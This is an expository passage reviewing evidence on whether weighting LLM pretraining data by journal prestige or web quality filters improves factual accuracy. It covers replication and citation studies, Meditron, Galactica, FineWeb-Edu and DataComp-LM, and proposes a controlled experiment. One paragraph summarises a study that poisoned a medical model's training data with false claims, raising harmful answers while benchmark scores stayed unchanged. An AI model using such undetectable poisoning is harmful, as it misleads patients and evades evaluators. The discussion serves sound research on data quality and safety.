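A model's answer also depends on documents that don't state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to passages in a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Many of the most influential passages did not contain the fact. They made the answer more likely by reinforcing general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer usually follows that kind of question. A keyword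 search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but those passages had less influence on the answer. The influential passages and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models and after more training.

Extra weight on a journal could therefore affect a model's answers to questions that none of the journal's papers address. If a journal prints mostly positive findings, a model trained on it five times might become more likely to say that any gene variant it is asked about affects the disease in question.

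### When the documents disagree

More exposure also makes a false claim easier for a model to recall, unless something in training favours true claims. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for such an effect by training models on maths problems that each appeared with one correct solution and one wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the two solutions equal probability.

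The result depended on whether the errors followed a pattern. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When they came from one false rule applied consistently, it assigned about 49%, so it did not favor the correct solution. A different kind of single-rule error did produce a small preference for the correct solution, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

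When the errors were consistent, the models preferred whichever version was more common. They preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of cases when 80% did. These figures suggest how a weight could backfire in the illustration with one false paper and four that contradict it. The false claim starts with 20% of the mentions, and a model would presumably favour the truth about nine times in ten. If the weight raises that share to 56%, the model would favour the false claim slightly more often than not. This extrapolates a long way from results for small models on school mathematics, and a real model can use other clues, such as how each paper describes its evidence.

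Random errors were much less damaging. Even when each correct solution appeared with four different wrong ones, the correct one kept 36% of the probability, though it made up only 20% of the text. Mistakes in several obscure papers partly cancel out if they differ, but a famous mistake does not, because everyone who cites it repeats the same claim.

### The prestige already in an ordinary corpus

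Even when every document in a corpus has a weight of 1, claims from famous papers appear more often because other documents repeat them. This repetition is uneven. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, while 1.3% receive more than 50. Papers in prestigious journals get some of this extra exposure because other authors tend to cite them more.

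The effect is visible in which papers models recall. Smith and colleagues looked up the real papers that models had cited correctly. Those from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A small model mostly recalls highly cited papers, even if its developer never weighted the training data by prestige.

Scientists sometimes cite unreliable findings more than reliable ones. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The estimated gap was largest in *Nature* and *Science*,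 although the differences between the three projects were not statistically significant.

The gap remained after the failed replications came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of later papers that cited findings that had failed to replicate, and only 12% of these citations acknowledged the failure. In training data made up of such papers, the original claim would appear without a warning about seven times as often as with one.

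The press release for the study said that papers which fail to replicate are cited "153 times more". In a blog post, Andrew Gelman and Carol Ting (2024) point out that 153 is the number of extra citations, not a multiple. They also object to dividing papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single new study passed a significance threshold. A reader of the post suggested that replicators may pick findings that are famous or look doubtful, which could create a link between citations and failure that doesn't exist in the wider literature. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using only projects with objective rules for choosing papers.

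Other analyses do not find the gap. *Revised* (2019), a blog analysis of about 100 papers from the main psychology replication project, found no link between replication and citations received in 2018. The data Dougherty and Horne analysed also pointed to no link. In clinical medicine, most of the very highly cited studies da Costa and colleagues could check had held up. It is therefore doubtful that failed findings generally attract more citations. But outside medicine, there is little sign that findings that replicate are cited more.

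Scientists react only modestly to failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate reduced later citations by 14% on average.

News coverage adds further copies of a study's findings. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies covered by newspapers with later meta-analyses and found that 49% agreed. The rate was 34% for the 53 studies that were the first to report a link and 56% for the follow-ups. Among first reports and among studies of lifestyle factors, those from journals with higher impact factors were no more likely to agree with the meta-analyses.

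Repetition can make a weight on the original paper almost irrelevant. Suppose the false paper and the four that contradict it are joined by 250 other documents that repeat the false claim and 25 that repeat each of the four corrections. The figure of 250 is close to the average number of citing papers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, while 25 is a guess. The false claim then has 71% of the mentions before any weighting. Training on the false paper five times adds only four mentions to 251, so the share stays at 71%, as it would if the paper were deleted.

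A prestige weight would matter more if many of the 250 documents were papers in top journals, since they would get the weight too. It would also matter more for a new or neglected paper that nobody has cited yet. The weight therefore most affects what a model learns from recent first reports, which often overstate effect sizes, and from specialised findings that few other documents mention.

### Paywalls

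A developer can weight only the text it has. Many prestigious journals charge for access and restrict copying, so the developer may have only the abstracts of many of their papers, which are usually free. *SCIENCEMETER* used abstracts partly because of data availability and copyright.

Paywalls can reverse the intended ranking. An abstract of 250 words is about 330 tokens, and a full paper might be 8,000. If the *Nature* paper on depression is paywalled, so that only its abstract is available, and the specialist paper is free, a weight of 5 gives the model about 1,700 tokens of the *Nature* paper and 8,000 of the specialist paper. These counts exaggerate the specialist paper's advantage, because most of a paper's tokens don't state its main claim. But the model would train on the *Nature* paper's headline finding five times without the sample size, failed analyses or caveats, which might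 have taught it to be cautious.

A developer could pay for access to the full texts. The weight would then partly reflect which publishers were willing to sell and at what price.

### Errors that come from accurate text

A model trained only on true sentences would still make some false statements. Krestnikov trained models on maths problems with only correct solutions, then compared the probability they assigned to the right answer with the probability they assigned to about 17 wrong ones. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned about a third of the probability to the wrong answers, although it had never seen them. The 86-million-parameter model assigned them less than 1%.

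Larger models can work out the rules of arithmetic, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday from a rule. In another test, Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs containing one name and compared the probability of the right name with that of about 2,800 others of the same type. An 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered text gave the right name a probability of 5.6%. It had learned what type of name belonged in that position, but mostly not which name.

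Pretraining makes this kind of guess more likely, because biographers give a date rather than say they don't know it. A model that has learned this pattern will produce a plausible date for someone it has learned nothing about. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must make up facts at a rate that the corpus determines.

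The number of facts that appear only once gives a rough idea of that rate. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in a corpus belong to people whose birthdays appear there exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of the birthdays in a fresh sample of similar text would belong to people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The model would have no basis for getting those right. Training on each document five times would leave no birthday that appears only once, but it would not add any of the missing ones.

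Models make such guesses when they produce academic references. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Smith and colleagues tested, produced 215 references, of which the researchers could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references in political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B named an author called Smith on all 24 topics. The models had learned the form of a citation and some common surnames, and used them to make up references where they had not learned real ones.

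Post-training can teach a model to decline such questions, and a search tool can find the answers. A source weight does neither, and it can widen the gaps in the model's knowledge. Suppose top journals make up 10% of the corpus and the developer gives them a weight of 5 without lengthening the training run. The training run then leaves out about 29% of the other documents, along with any fact that appears only in those documents.

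## Experiments that select training papers by journal rank

A few research teams have trained models on papers chosen partly by journal rank or citations. In the two most direct comparisons with models trained on unselected papers, average scores barely differed. Neither comparison measured truthfulness.

### Filtering abstracts by journal rank

Laï-king and Paroubek started from BERT-base, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on PubMed abstracts. BERT learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. It can't hold a conversation, so researchers usually adapt it to one narrow task.

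Laï-king and Paroubek ranked the abstracts, 15.9 billion tokens in all, by their journal's h-index or SJR and kept the top or middle 25% or 50%. For comparison, they also kept random samples of 25% and 50%. Every model trained for the same number of steps, enough for one pass through the full set, so models trained on 50% of the abstracts went through them twice and those trained on 25% went through them four times.

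They then adapted each model to 11 datasets from BLURB, a set of biomedical language tests. The table gives the average score, with each type of task counting equally.

| Abstracts kept | 25% of the set | 50% of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Middle by h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Top by h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Middle by SJR | 78.41 | Not run |
| Top by SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |

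BERT-base scored 75.89 before this extra training. Training on abstracts added at least 2.4 points, and the choice of abstracts changed the score by at most 0.39. The top half by h-index did best and the top quarter did worst, which isn't the pattern we would expect if prestigious journals supplied better training text. Repetition doesn't explain the drop from the top half to the top quarter, because the random quarter did as well as the random half.

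Laï-king and Paroubek conclude that selecting papers by journal metrics is no better than selecting them at random. Their suggestion that the h-index works better than SJR is doubtful, because the four h-index models averaged 78.50 and the three SJR models 78.47. Both averages were slightly below that of the models trained on randomly selected papers.

They drew only one random sample of each size, so we don't know how much these scores vary by chance. They repeated the adaptation to each task five or ten times, but trained each model on its abstracts only once. A different random half of the abstracts could have scored a few tenths of a point higher or lower.

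They also never trained a model on the lowest-ranked abstracts alone, because so many had an SJR of zero. But presumably about half of the abstracts in the random half came from the lower half of the h-index ranking, while none of those in the top half did. Training on the top half instead raised the average by only 0.09 points. This is weak evidence that ordinary low-ranked journals do little harm to these skills, though it doesn't rule out harm from a small group of worthless journals.

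More importantly, most of the tasks don't depend on whether the training text is true. In five of the datasets, the model has to find the names of chemicals, diseases or genes in a passage. In another, GAD, it has to decide whether a sentence reports a link between a gene and a disease. If the sentence came from the imaginary *Nature* paper in the opening example, the correct answer would be yes, even if the gene variant had no effect on depression.

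Two datasets contain biomedical questions, but they aren't much help either. On PubMedQA, whose questions come with text from an abstract, BERT-base scored 55.24% before the extra training, and none of the nine new models beat that. Four of them averaged exactly 55.20% over ten attempts, which suggests they had learned to give the same answer to every question.

The results might also differ for a modern model trained on full papers. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and larger models tend to learn more from each exposure to a fact. Laï-king and Paroubek suggest trying full texts, where each selected document would have more influence.

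### Repeating higher-scoring papers

In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) tested a source weight on a larger model while developing Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2. They compared several possible training corpora using the 7-billion-parameter version. One corpus was 39.2 billion tokens of full papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. For another, they removed animal studies, preprints and retracted papers, and repeated the papers that scored highest on quality criteria such as publication type, recency and citations. *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) reports that the criteria also included journal reputation.

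Training on the weighted corpus gave an average score of 54.7% on four medical tests, compared with 54.6% for training on the plain papers. The score on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, rose from 54.5% to 57.2%. The other three scores fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The largest fall, on PubMedQA, was equal to six of the 500 questions.

Hernández Cano and colleagues describe this as weaker performance, but they were comparing the weighted corpus with a mixture that also contained 400 million tokens of general text and averaged 56.2%. The plain papers are a fairer comparison because the weighted corpus had no general text either, and the two tied. Adding about 1% general text helped much more than weighting the papers.

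The trial can't isolate the effect of prestige because it changed several things at once. Removing retracted papers could have helped while favouring highly cited ones did harm, or the reverse. Hernández Cano and colleagues also suggest that the weighted corpus might have had benefits their tests couldn't detect, such as making the model less likely to state findings that nobody has tested in humans. They didn't check for this because it would have required expert judgements that are hard to collect.

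They did test truthfulness in the final Meditron models, but the corpus for those models didn't use the weights. On TruthfulQA questions about health, nutrition, psychology and science, Meditron-7B averaged 28.3%, compared with 12.6% for Llama 2. PMC-Llama-7B, which another team had trained on PubMed Central papers and medical textbooks, averaged 2.5%. The samples are small, with nine questions on science. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that more medical papers will make a model more truthful.

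### Galactica's journal filter

Galactica is probably the best-known model trained with a journal filter. Meta trained it on 106 billion tokens of papers, reference works, code and scientific databases to test whether a carefully chosen corpus could replace the usual mass of web text, which can teach a model misinformation (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The researchers estimated each journal's impact factor from its number of papers and the citations those papers had received, and excluded journals that scored below 1.

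This filter applied only to the full papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, which supplied 18 billion tokens, or 17% of the corpus. Preprints from arXiv, which need not have passed any journal's review, supplied 35 billion. Taylor and colleagues also excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics and sociology, from the Semantic Scholar papers because of concerns about quality. Galactica is therefore a poor test of prestige filtering in the fields where researchers have run many of the large replication projects.

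On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time. OPT and BLOOM, two general models of similar or larger size, scored 21% and 19%. Random guessing would score a little over 20%. The three smallest Galactica models all scored 19%, so the selected corpus didn't noticeably help them.

Taylor and colleagues infer that training data alone can't explain why models do badly on this test. That seems fair, but their result is weak evidence about whether journal filters work. Their filter only excluded some obscure journals from a sixth of the corpus, which was unlikely to correct beliefs like the superstition about broken mirrors.

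The lead over OPT and BLOOM cannot be attributed to the filter either. Galactica's training text also included questions with answers and other worked examples, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these from the effect of the scientific corpus. They also did not isolate the effect of the journal filter.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it within three days, after users posted examples of fluent but false scientific text. In the Galactica paper, Taylor and colleagues asked a model with 6.7 billion parameters to name the paper behind various machine-learning methods. It was right for 79% of the methods cited at least 500 times in the corpus. For methods cited only once, it was right 14% of the time and made up a paper 55% of the time. Excluding low-impact journals does not give a model more text about rarely cited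 methods.

### Later ways of choosing papers

More recent work on choosing scientific text has mostly used signals other than the journal. Touchent and colleagues object to scoring whole articles, because a weak article can contain valuable passages. They had a large language model rate 400,000 of 133 million paragraphs from PubMed Central, on a scale from 1 to 5, for usefulness in college-level teaching. They trained a smaller model on these ratings and used it to rate the rest.

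To test the ratings, the researchers continued training a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 33.6 billion tokens from each of several versions of the corpus. Dropping paragraphs rated below 3 left the average on nine medical tests almost unchanged, at 60.29% compared with 60.41% for the full corpus. Scores rose by 1.2 points on MedMCQA but fell by 2.9 on college medicine.

They also tried a weight of 10 on articles that were mainly about patient care. The score on a professional medicine test rose by 4 points (11 of its 272 questions), but the average over all nine tests fell to 58.70%, below the model's 59.09% before any of this training. A heavy weight on the *New England Journal of Medicine* might have a similar effect, because it would also shift the training text towards clinical topics. The best version combined the filter with several other changes and averaged 61.08%.

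Citations have also served directly as a training signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes 720,341 pairs of papers used to train a model to judge which of two papers would have more impact. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and period, and one had clearly more citations than the other. A model could become very good at this task without becoming any better at telling whether a finding is true.

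*Med-R²* (2025) and *Med-R³* (2025) rank evidence by type of study, with systematic reviews at the top and case reports or expert opinion at the bottom. They apply this ranking to documents they look up when a user asks a question, not to pretraining data.

### Would standard tests notice false claims?

The near-ties may not be reassuring, because an experiment with deliberate misinformation suggests that the tests could miss a change in what a model has learned about disputed findings. Alber and colleagues (2025) added false medical claims to a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which summarises the experiment, reports that the false text made up only 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. In a corpus the size of Meditron's plain papers, 0.001% would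 be about 390,000 tokens, or roughly 50 full papers.

The experiment by Alber and colleagues is only loosely comparable to training on journal articles, because it used text meant to mislead, whereas false findings in journals are usually honest mistakes, spread over many topics and often accompanied by caveats. But medical exams mostly test settled facts that many documents repeat. Weighting by prestige mainly affects what a model learns from new or little-discussed papers, which such exams rarely cover.

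Suppose 20 of an exam's 1,000 questions depend on disputed findings, and a prestige weight changes the model's answers to five of them. The score would move by at most half a percentage point, which nobody would notice because the margin of error for a single score on 1,000 questions is about 3 points. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* draws a similar lesson from research on deliberate misinformation, and recommends also checking models' answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

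### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would train four versions of the same model for the same number of tokens, varying only which papers the developer repeats.

| Version | Papers repeated five times |
|---|---|
| Natural | None |
| Prestige | The top tenth by journal rank |
| Shuffled | A random tenth |
| Inverted | The bottom tenth by journal rank |

The shuffled version matters most because it has as much repetition as the prestige version but doesn't favor prestigious journals. Any difference between the two should come from journal rank. If papers in prestigious journals are more reliable, the prestige version should be the most accurate of the three weighted versions and the inverted version the least. If the shuffled version does worse than the natural one, repetition itself hurts performance.

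The experimenters would need to choose the repeated papers within each field and year. Otherwise, the prestige version might contain more medicine and less ecology than the others, and the results would partly reflect the difference in topics. They could use each journal's rank at the time the paper appeared. *MedConclusion* (2026), a dataset of abstracts from 3,772 journals, includes each journal's SJR over time. For the shuffled version, it would be best to pick whole journals at random, since papers in the same journal share topics and a style. All versions should use only papers with full text available, because paywalls could otherwise leave only abstracts for the favoured papers.

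Each version needs several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Touchent and colleagues' runs took about 8,700 GPU-hours each, so three runs of each version would take roughly 104,000 GPU-hours. That estimate is for further training an existing model, which may already have learned the famous findings. Training from scratch would be a cleaner test but would take far more computing time.

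In the first test, experimenters would ask the model whether claims with known replication outcomes, such as the 274 from the SCORE project, are true. For some of these claims, the corpus should contain the original paper but nothing about the replication. The original papers have to stay in the corpus because the experiment varies their weight, although experimenters usually delete source papers. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes removing every paper behind the PubMedQA and BioASQ questions. For the other claims, the corpus should contain both the original and the replication, to show whether the extra weight keeps the model from learning corrections published in less prestigious journals.

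In the second test, the model would give effect sizes. If the original paper reported a correlation of 0.25 and the replication found 0.10, a model that repeated the original figure would be off by 0.15. This difference is a safer score than the ratio of the two figures, which becomes very large when a replication finds almost no effect.

A useful third set of claims comes from medicine. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes 395 practices that were standard until randomised trials overturned them. The experimenters would have to add similar practices that later trials confirmed, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting every practice.

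Experimenters should also ask about each claim in several ways, because a model can memorise a text without being able to use it. In *Teaching Specific Scientific Knowledge into Large Language Models through Additional Training*, Hatakeyama-Sato, Igarashi and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 up to five times on a short text about an invented polymer. The model memorised the text but scored only 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on simple questions about it. So if the prestige and shuffled versions score the same, the repeated papers may simply not have affected the answers. To find out, the experimenters could check whether the prestige version endorses more claims from prestigious journals, true or false, than the shuffled version.

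The hardest part would be finding enough claims. If two versions of the model gave different answers to 15% of the claims, the experimenters would need about 470 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. In the earlier illustration, a weight of 5 changed the share of replicable findings in the training papers by 1.3 points. Detecting a 1.3-point difference in accuracy would take about 7,000 claims, many more than the SCORE project tested.

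The experimenters could learn more from each claim by measuring the probability the model assigns to "true" instead of recording only yes or no. They would also be more likely to find an effect if they tested disputed claims that few papers mention, because a weight can change the balance much more there.

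## What quality filtering of web text does for factual accuracy

Few researchers have selected training papers by journal rank, but many have filtered web pages by quality and compared the resulting models with ones trained on less filtered text. Filtering usually helps, whereas choosing abstracts by journal rank made almost no difference in the PubMed experiment. However, most of the measured gains are on exam questions, and it is much less clear that filtering helps a model recall facts or reject popular falsehoods. In a direct test, a well-known type of filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

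### How developers build a quality filter

Most web text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, menus and adverts. Developers first filter this text with simple rules, such as dropping pages that aren't in English, repeat the same lines or contain few common words like "the" and "of". Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied a standard set of these rules to a sample of Common Crawl and kept 13% of the tokens.

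Developers then usually add a learned filter, which they build in four steps.

1. Collect examples of good text, or have a large language model grade a sample of pages.
2. Train a small classifier to tell the good examples from ordinary web pages, or to predict the grades.
3. Use the classifier to score every page in the corpus.
4. Choose a threshold and drop the pages that score below it.

Filters differ mostly in the first step. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 imitated reference sources. Its good examples came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the classifier learned to tell these from random pages in Common Crawl. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a perfect classifier of this kind would give each page the score

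R / (R + W),

where R is the probability of that text in the reference set and W is its probability in ordinary web text. A page that is four times as probable in the reference set scores 0.8. Truth affects the score only if true pages resemble the reference set more than false ones do. Suppose one health site says that a gene variant doubles the risk of depression, and another says that it has no effect. If both sites write like Wikipedia, both will score well.

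A page can also score well because it is unlike the ordinary web. When Nait Saada and colleagues made their filters stricter, their models generally got better at school science questions, but for most reference sets they eventually got worse at predicting the reference texts. The filters seemed to work mainly by removing noisy pages, and much less by finding pages that resembled the reference set.

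Other filters select for educational value. The best known produced FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The FineWeb team had Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. They then trained a classifier on 410,000 of the grades and applied it to 15 trillion tokens of web text that had already passed the simple rules. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

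A third approach rates text on several criteria. For QuRating, Alexander Wettig and colleagues asked a language model which of two passages was better on writing style, required expertise, educational value, or facts and trivia, then converted these comparisons into scores. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined 25 scores, including QuRating's four, the FineWeb-Edu score and simple measures such as word counts. To decide how much each score should count, they trained a few hundred tiny models on text selected with different random weights, measured how well each model predicted other text, and fitted a formula to find the best weights. Educational value received the largest weight, at 5.6% of the total, and writing style received almost none.

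Even the score for facts and trivia only reflects whether a passage contains specific facts. No step in the process checks them against another source, so the score doesn't measure truth.

### What the scores measure

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a filter like GPT-3's scores reliable news higher than unreliable news. This is the closest web parallel to asking whether prestigious journals publish more reliable papers. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description, using 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as good examples and the same amount of Common Crawl text for contrast. The rebuilt filter told the two apart with 92% accuracy on text it had not trained on.

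They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking website had rated as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it had rated as unreliable. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets counted as high quality.

A p-value of 0.085 doesn't rule out a difference between reliable and unreliable articles, but with this many articles any difference must be small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two groups' pass rates at any threshold. The p-value and the number of articles imply that this gap was only about 2 percentage points, so no threshold would have removed a much larger share of the unreliable articles than of the reliable ones.

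The test is limited because its ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles. An unreliable outlet also publishes accurate stories, so even a filter that could detect false ones might show only a modest gap. But journal scores have the same limitation.

Gururangan and colleagues also identified factors that do affect the scores. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces from US high school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 percentage points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Articles about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Across 968 schools, newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. For example, scores were 1 point higher where home values were twice as high.

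The scores also differed from expert judgements of writing. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks (r = 0.12). They depended far more on the essay question, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

Educational filters are sensitive to style too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. Two NVIDIA filters gave the rewritten pages an even larger boost. These numbers are approximate because the model probably changed the content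 of some pages by mistake. Still, a false claim written like an encyclopedia article seems more likely to get into a corpus than a forum post that corrects it.

Part of the problem is the model that grades the pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students grade 100 pages using the FineWeb instructions, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

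### Gains on exam questions

Filters can improve a model without measuring truth, because a model learns very little from much of the web. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time. To test filtering, they ran C4, a public corpus of web pages, through a filter that Google had used for its own models. They trained each model further on question answering before testing it.

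When Longpre and colleagues dropped the 9% of text with the lowest quality scores, performance improved by 2.5% on average. Stricter filters helped less, and dropping the lowest-scoring 54% improved performance by 0.7%. Dropping the highest-scoring 27% instead reduced performance by 3.1%.

The mildest filter improved answers to biomedical questions by 6.1% and academic ones by 6.4%, but made answers about books 2.2% worse. Text from books scores high on this filter, while research papers and PubMed abstracts score low, so a developer could not have predicted these results from the scores. A strict filter of this kind would remove much of the text that weighting by prestige is supposed to favour.

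Later filters produced larger gains. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a public contest in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train identical models on the results. The organisers' best filter took its examples of good text from a collection of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It kept the highest-scoring 10% of the pages that had passed the simple rules. The table shows the results for this filter and two others.

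| Filter | Model size | Test | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | ARC | 46% | 57% |
| DataComp-LM | 7 billion | MMLU | 25.5% | 38.3% |
| Meta-rater | 1.3 billion | School science | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Meta-rater | 1.3 billion | Common sense | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| Meta-rater | 1.3 billion | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | 31.6% |

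MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. ARC consists of school science questions and supplies two of the three tests in Meta-rater's science category, which Zhuang and colleagues call "general knowledge." The large DataComp-LM gain depended on the training settings. With a lower learning rate, the same filter raised the MMLU score only from 25.4% to 29.2%.

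All three filters helped most with the kind of knowledge that schools teach, partly because they select for that kind of text. The FineWeb team filtered for grade-school knowledge, which is what ARC tests. Nait Saada and colleagues went further and used ARC questions as the reference set, and this filter gave the best ARC results of any they tried.

In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the FineWeb-Edu filter improved a model about as much as doubling its training text. The model scored 43.8% on average after training on 30 billion random tokens and 45.7% after training on 60 billion. With the filter, it scored 45.8% after 30 billion. Their own combination of 25 scores reached 47.0%, and its advantage over random text was about as large in a model with 7.2 billion parameters.

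Results from 2026 are mostly similar. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significant gains on eight common tests for versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 172 billion filtered tokens. It also reports that its filter did better than one like FineWeb-Edu's, but the two filters used different language models as graders, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### The most-linked websites

The DataComp-LM contest also included a PageRank filter, which closely resembles weighting by journal prestige. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, gives a high score to pages that many other pages link to, and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. SJR does the same with citations between journals. DataComp-LM scored whole websites, so every page on a site got the same score, just as every paper in a journal does.

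They sorted their cleaned web text into fifths by PageRank and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each fifth. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all websites | 27.8 |
| Most-linked fifth | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Third fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
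| Least-linked fifth | 27.1 |

The most-linked websites produced the worst model. The margin was small, and the team did not measure how much scores vary between runs, so the results do not show that obscure websites are better. They suggest that a site's standing on the web is a poor predictor of how useful its text is for training, and that a mixture of sites may be better than any one tier.

Respected sources did not work especially well as examples for a filter. Models with 7 billion parameters had an average score of 35.7 when the filter used Wikipedia as its good examples, 37.5 when it used a mixture like GPT-3's, and 41.0 when it used instructions and simple explanations.

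Adding respected sources to the corpus had mixed results. The team replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, computer code, arXiv research papers and answers from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. This raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the text had passed the best filter. Adding only the arXiv papers that scored highest on that filter changed the score from 31.7 to 31.5. These tests mostly cover common sense, reading and general knowledge, so they might miss a benefit for scientific questions.

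Even experts found it hard to pick useful text. Sixteen AI professors and graduate students judged about 500 web pages for the DataComp-LM team. The filter that agreed with them most, at about 82% on a standard measure, produced a model that scored about 28.5, while several filters that agreed with them less produced models scoring above 31.

### Recalling facts

MMLU questions are multiple choice, so a model can often rule out the wrong options by reasoning, and the facts it needs usually appear on many web pages. SimpleQA requires the model to recall a particular name or date that may appear on only a few.

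There is some evidence that filtering also helps with recall. Zhuang and colleagues report that Meta-rater beat the other filters on MMLU and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. In a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Feiyu Duan and colleagues describe a filter designed to select for knowledge. It scores a text by how many known terms from different subjects it contains and how varied they are, and they report gains on tests that require a lot of knowledge. But a page that mentions many real drugs and diseases would score well even if its claims about which drug treats which disease were all wrong.

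*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares models with 350 million parameters trained on filtered or random German web text. After the models were trained to follow instructions, 14.2% of responses were correct with the educational filter, compared with 9.1% with random text. The filter left so little text that the model read it 3.2 times on average, which suggests that better text can be worth moderate repetition. However, the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from better recall or better reasoning.

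The phi series, a family of small models from Microsoft, is the clearest evidence that quality filtering can fail to improve factual accuracy. Marah Abdin and colleagues trained the models on heavily filtered web text and on synthetic text written by other language models. In their 2024 report on phi-3, they said they deliberately removed some facts. They argued that the result of a Premier League football match might be good training data for a very large model, but that removing such facts leaves a small model more capacity for reasoning.

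Phi-4, a later model with 14 billion parameters, did very well for its size on mathematics and science exams but answered only 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, answered about 5% correctly, and Llama 3.3, which is five times as large, answered 21%. Abdin and colleagues attribute phi-4's limited factual knowledge to its size, and say that it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible name.

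Size can't be the whole explanation, because their own experiments showed that the training text also matters. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters only on synthetic text and compared it with a phi-3 model of similar size. The model trained on synthetic text scored about 12 points higher at writing code but about 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When they added web pages that a language model had rewritten, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to about 8 points. Synthetic text that explains how to solve problems apparently can't replace a varied collection of pages about people, places and events.

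### What filters remove

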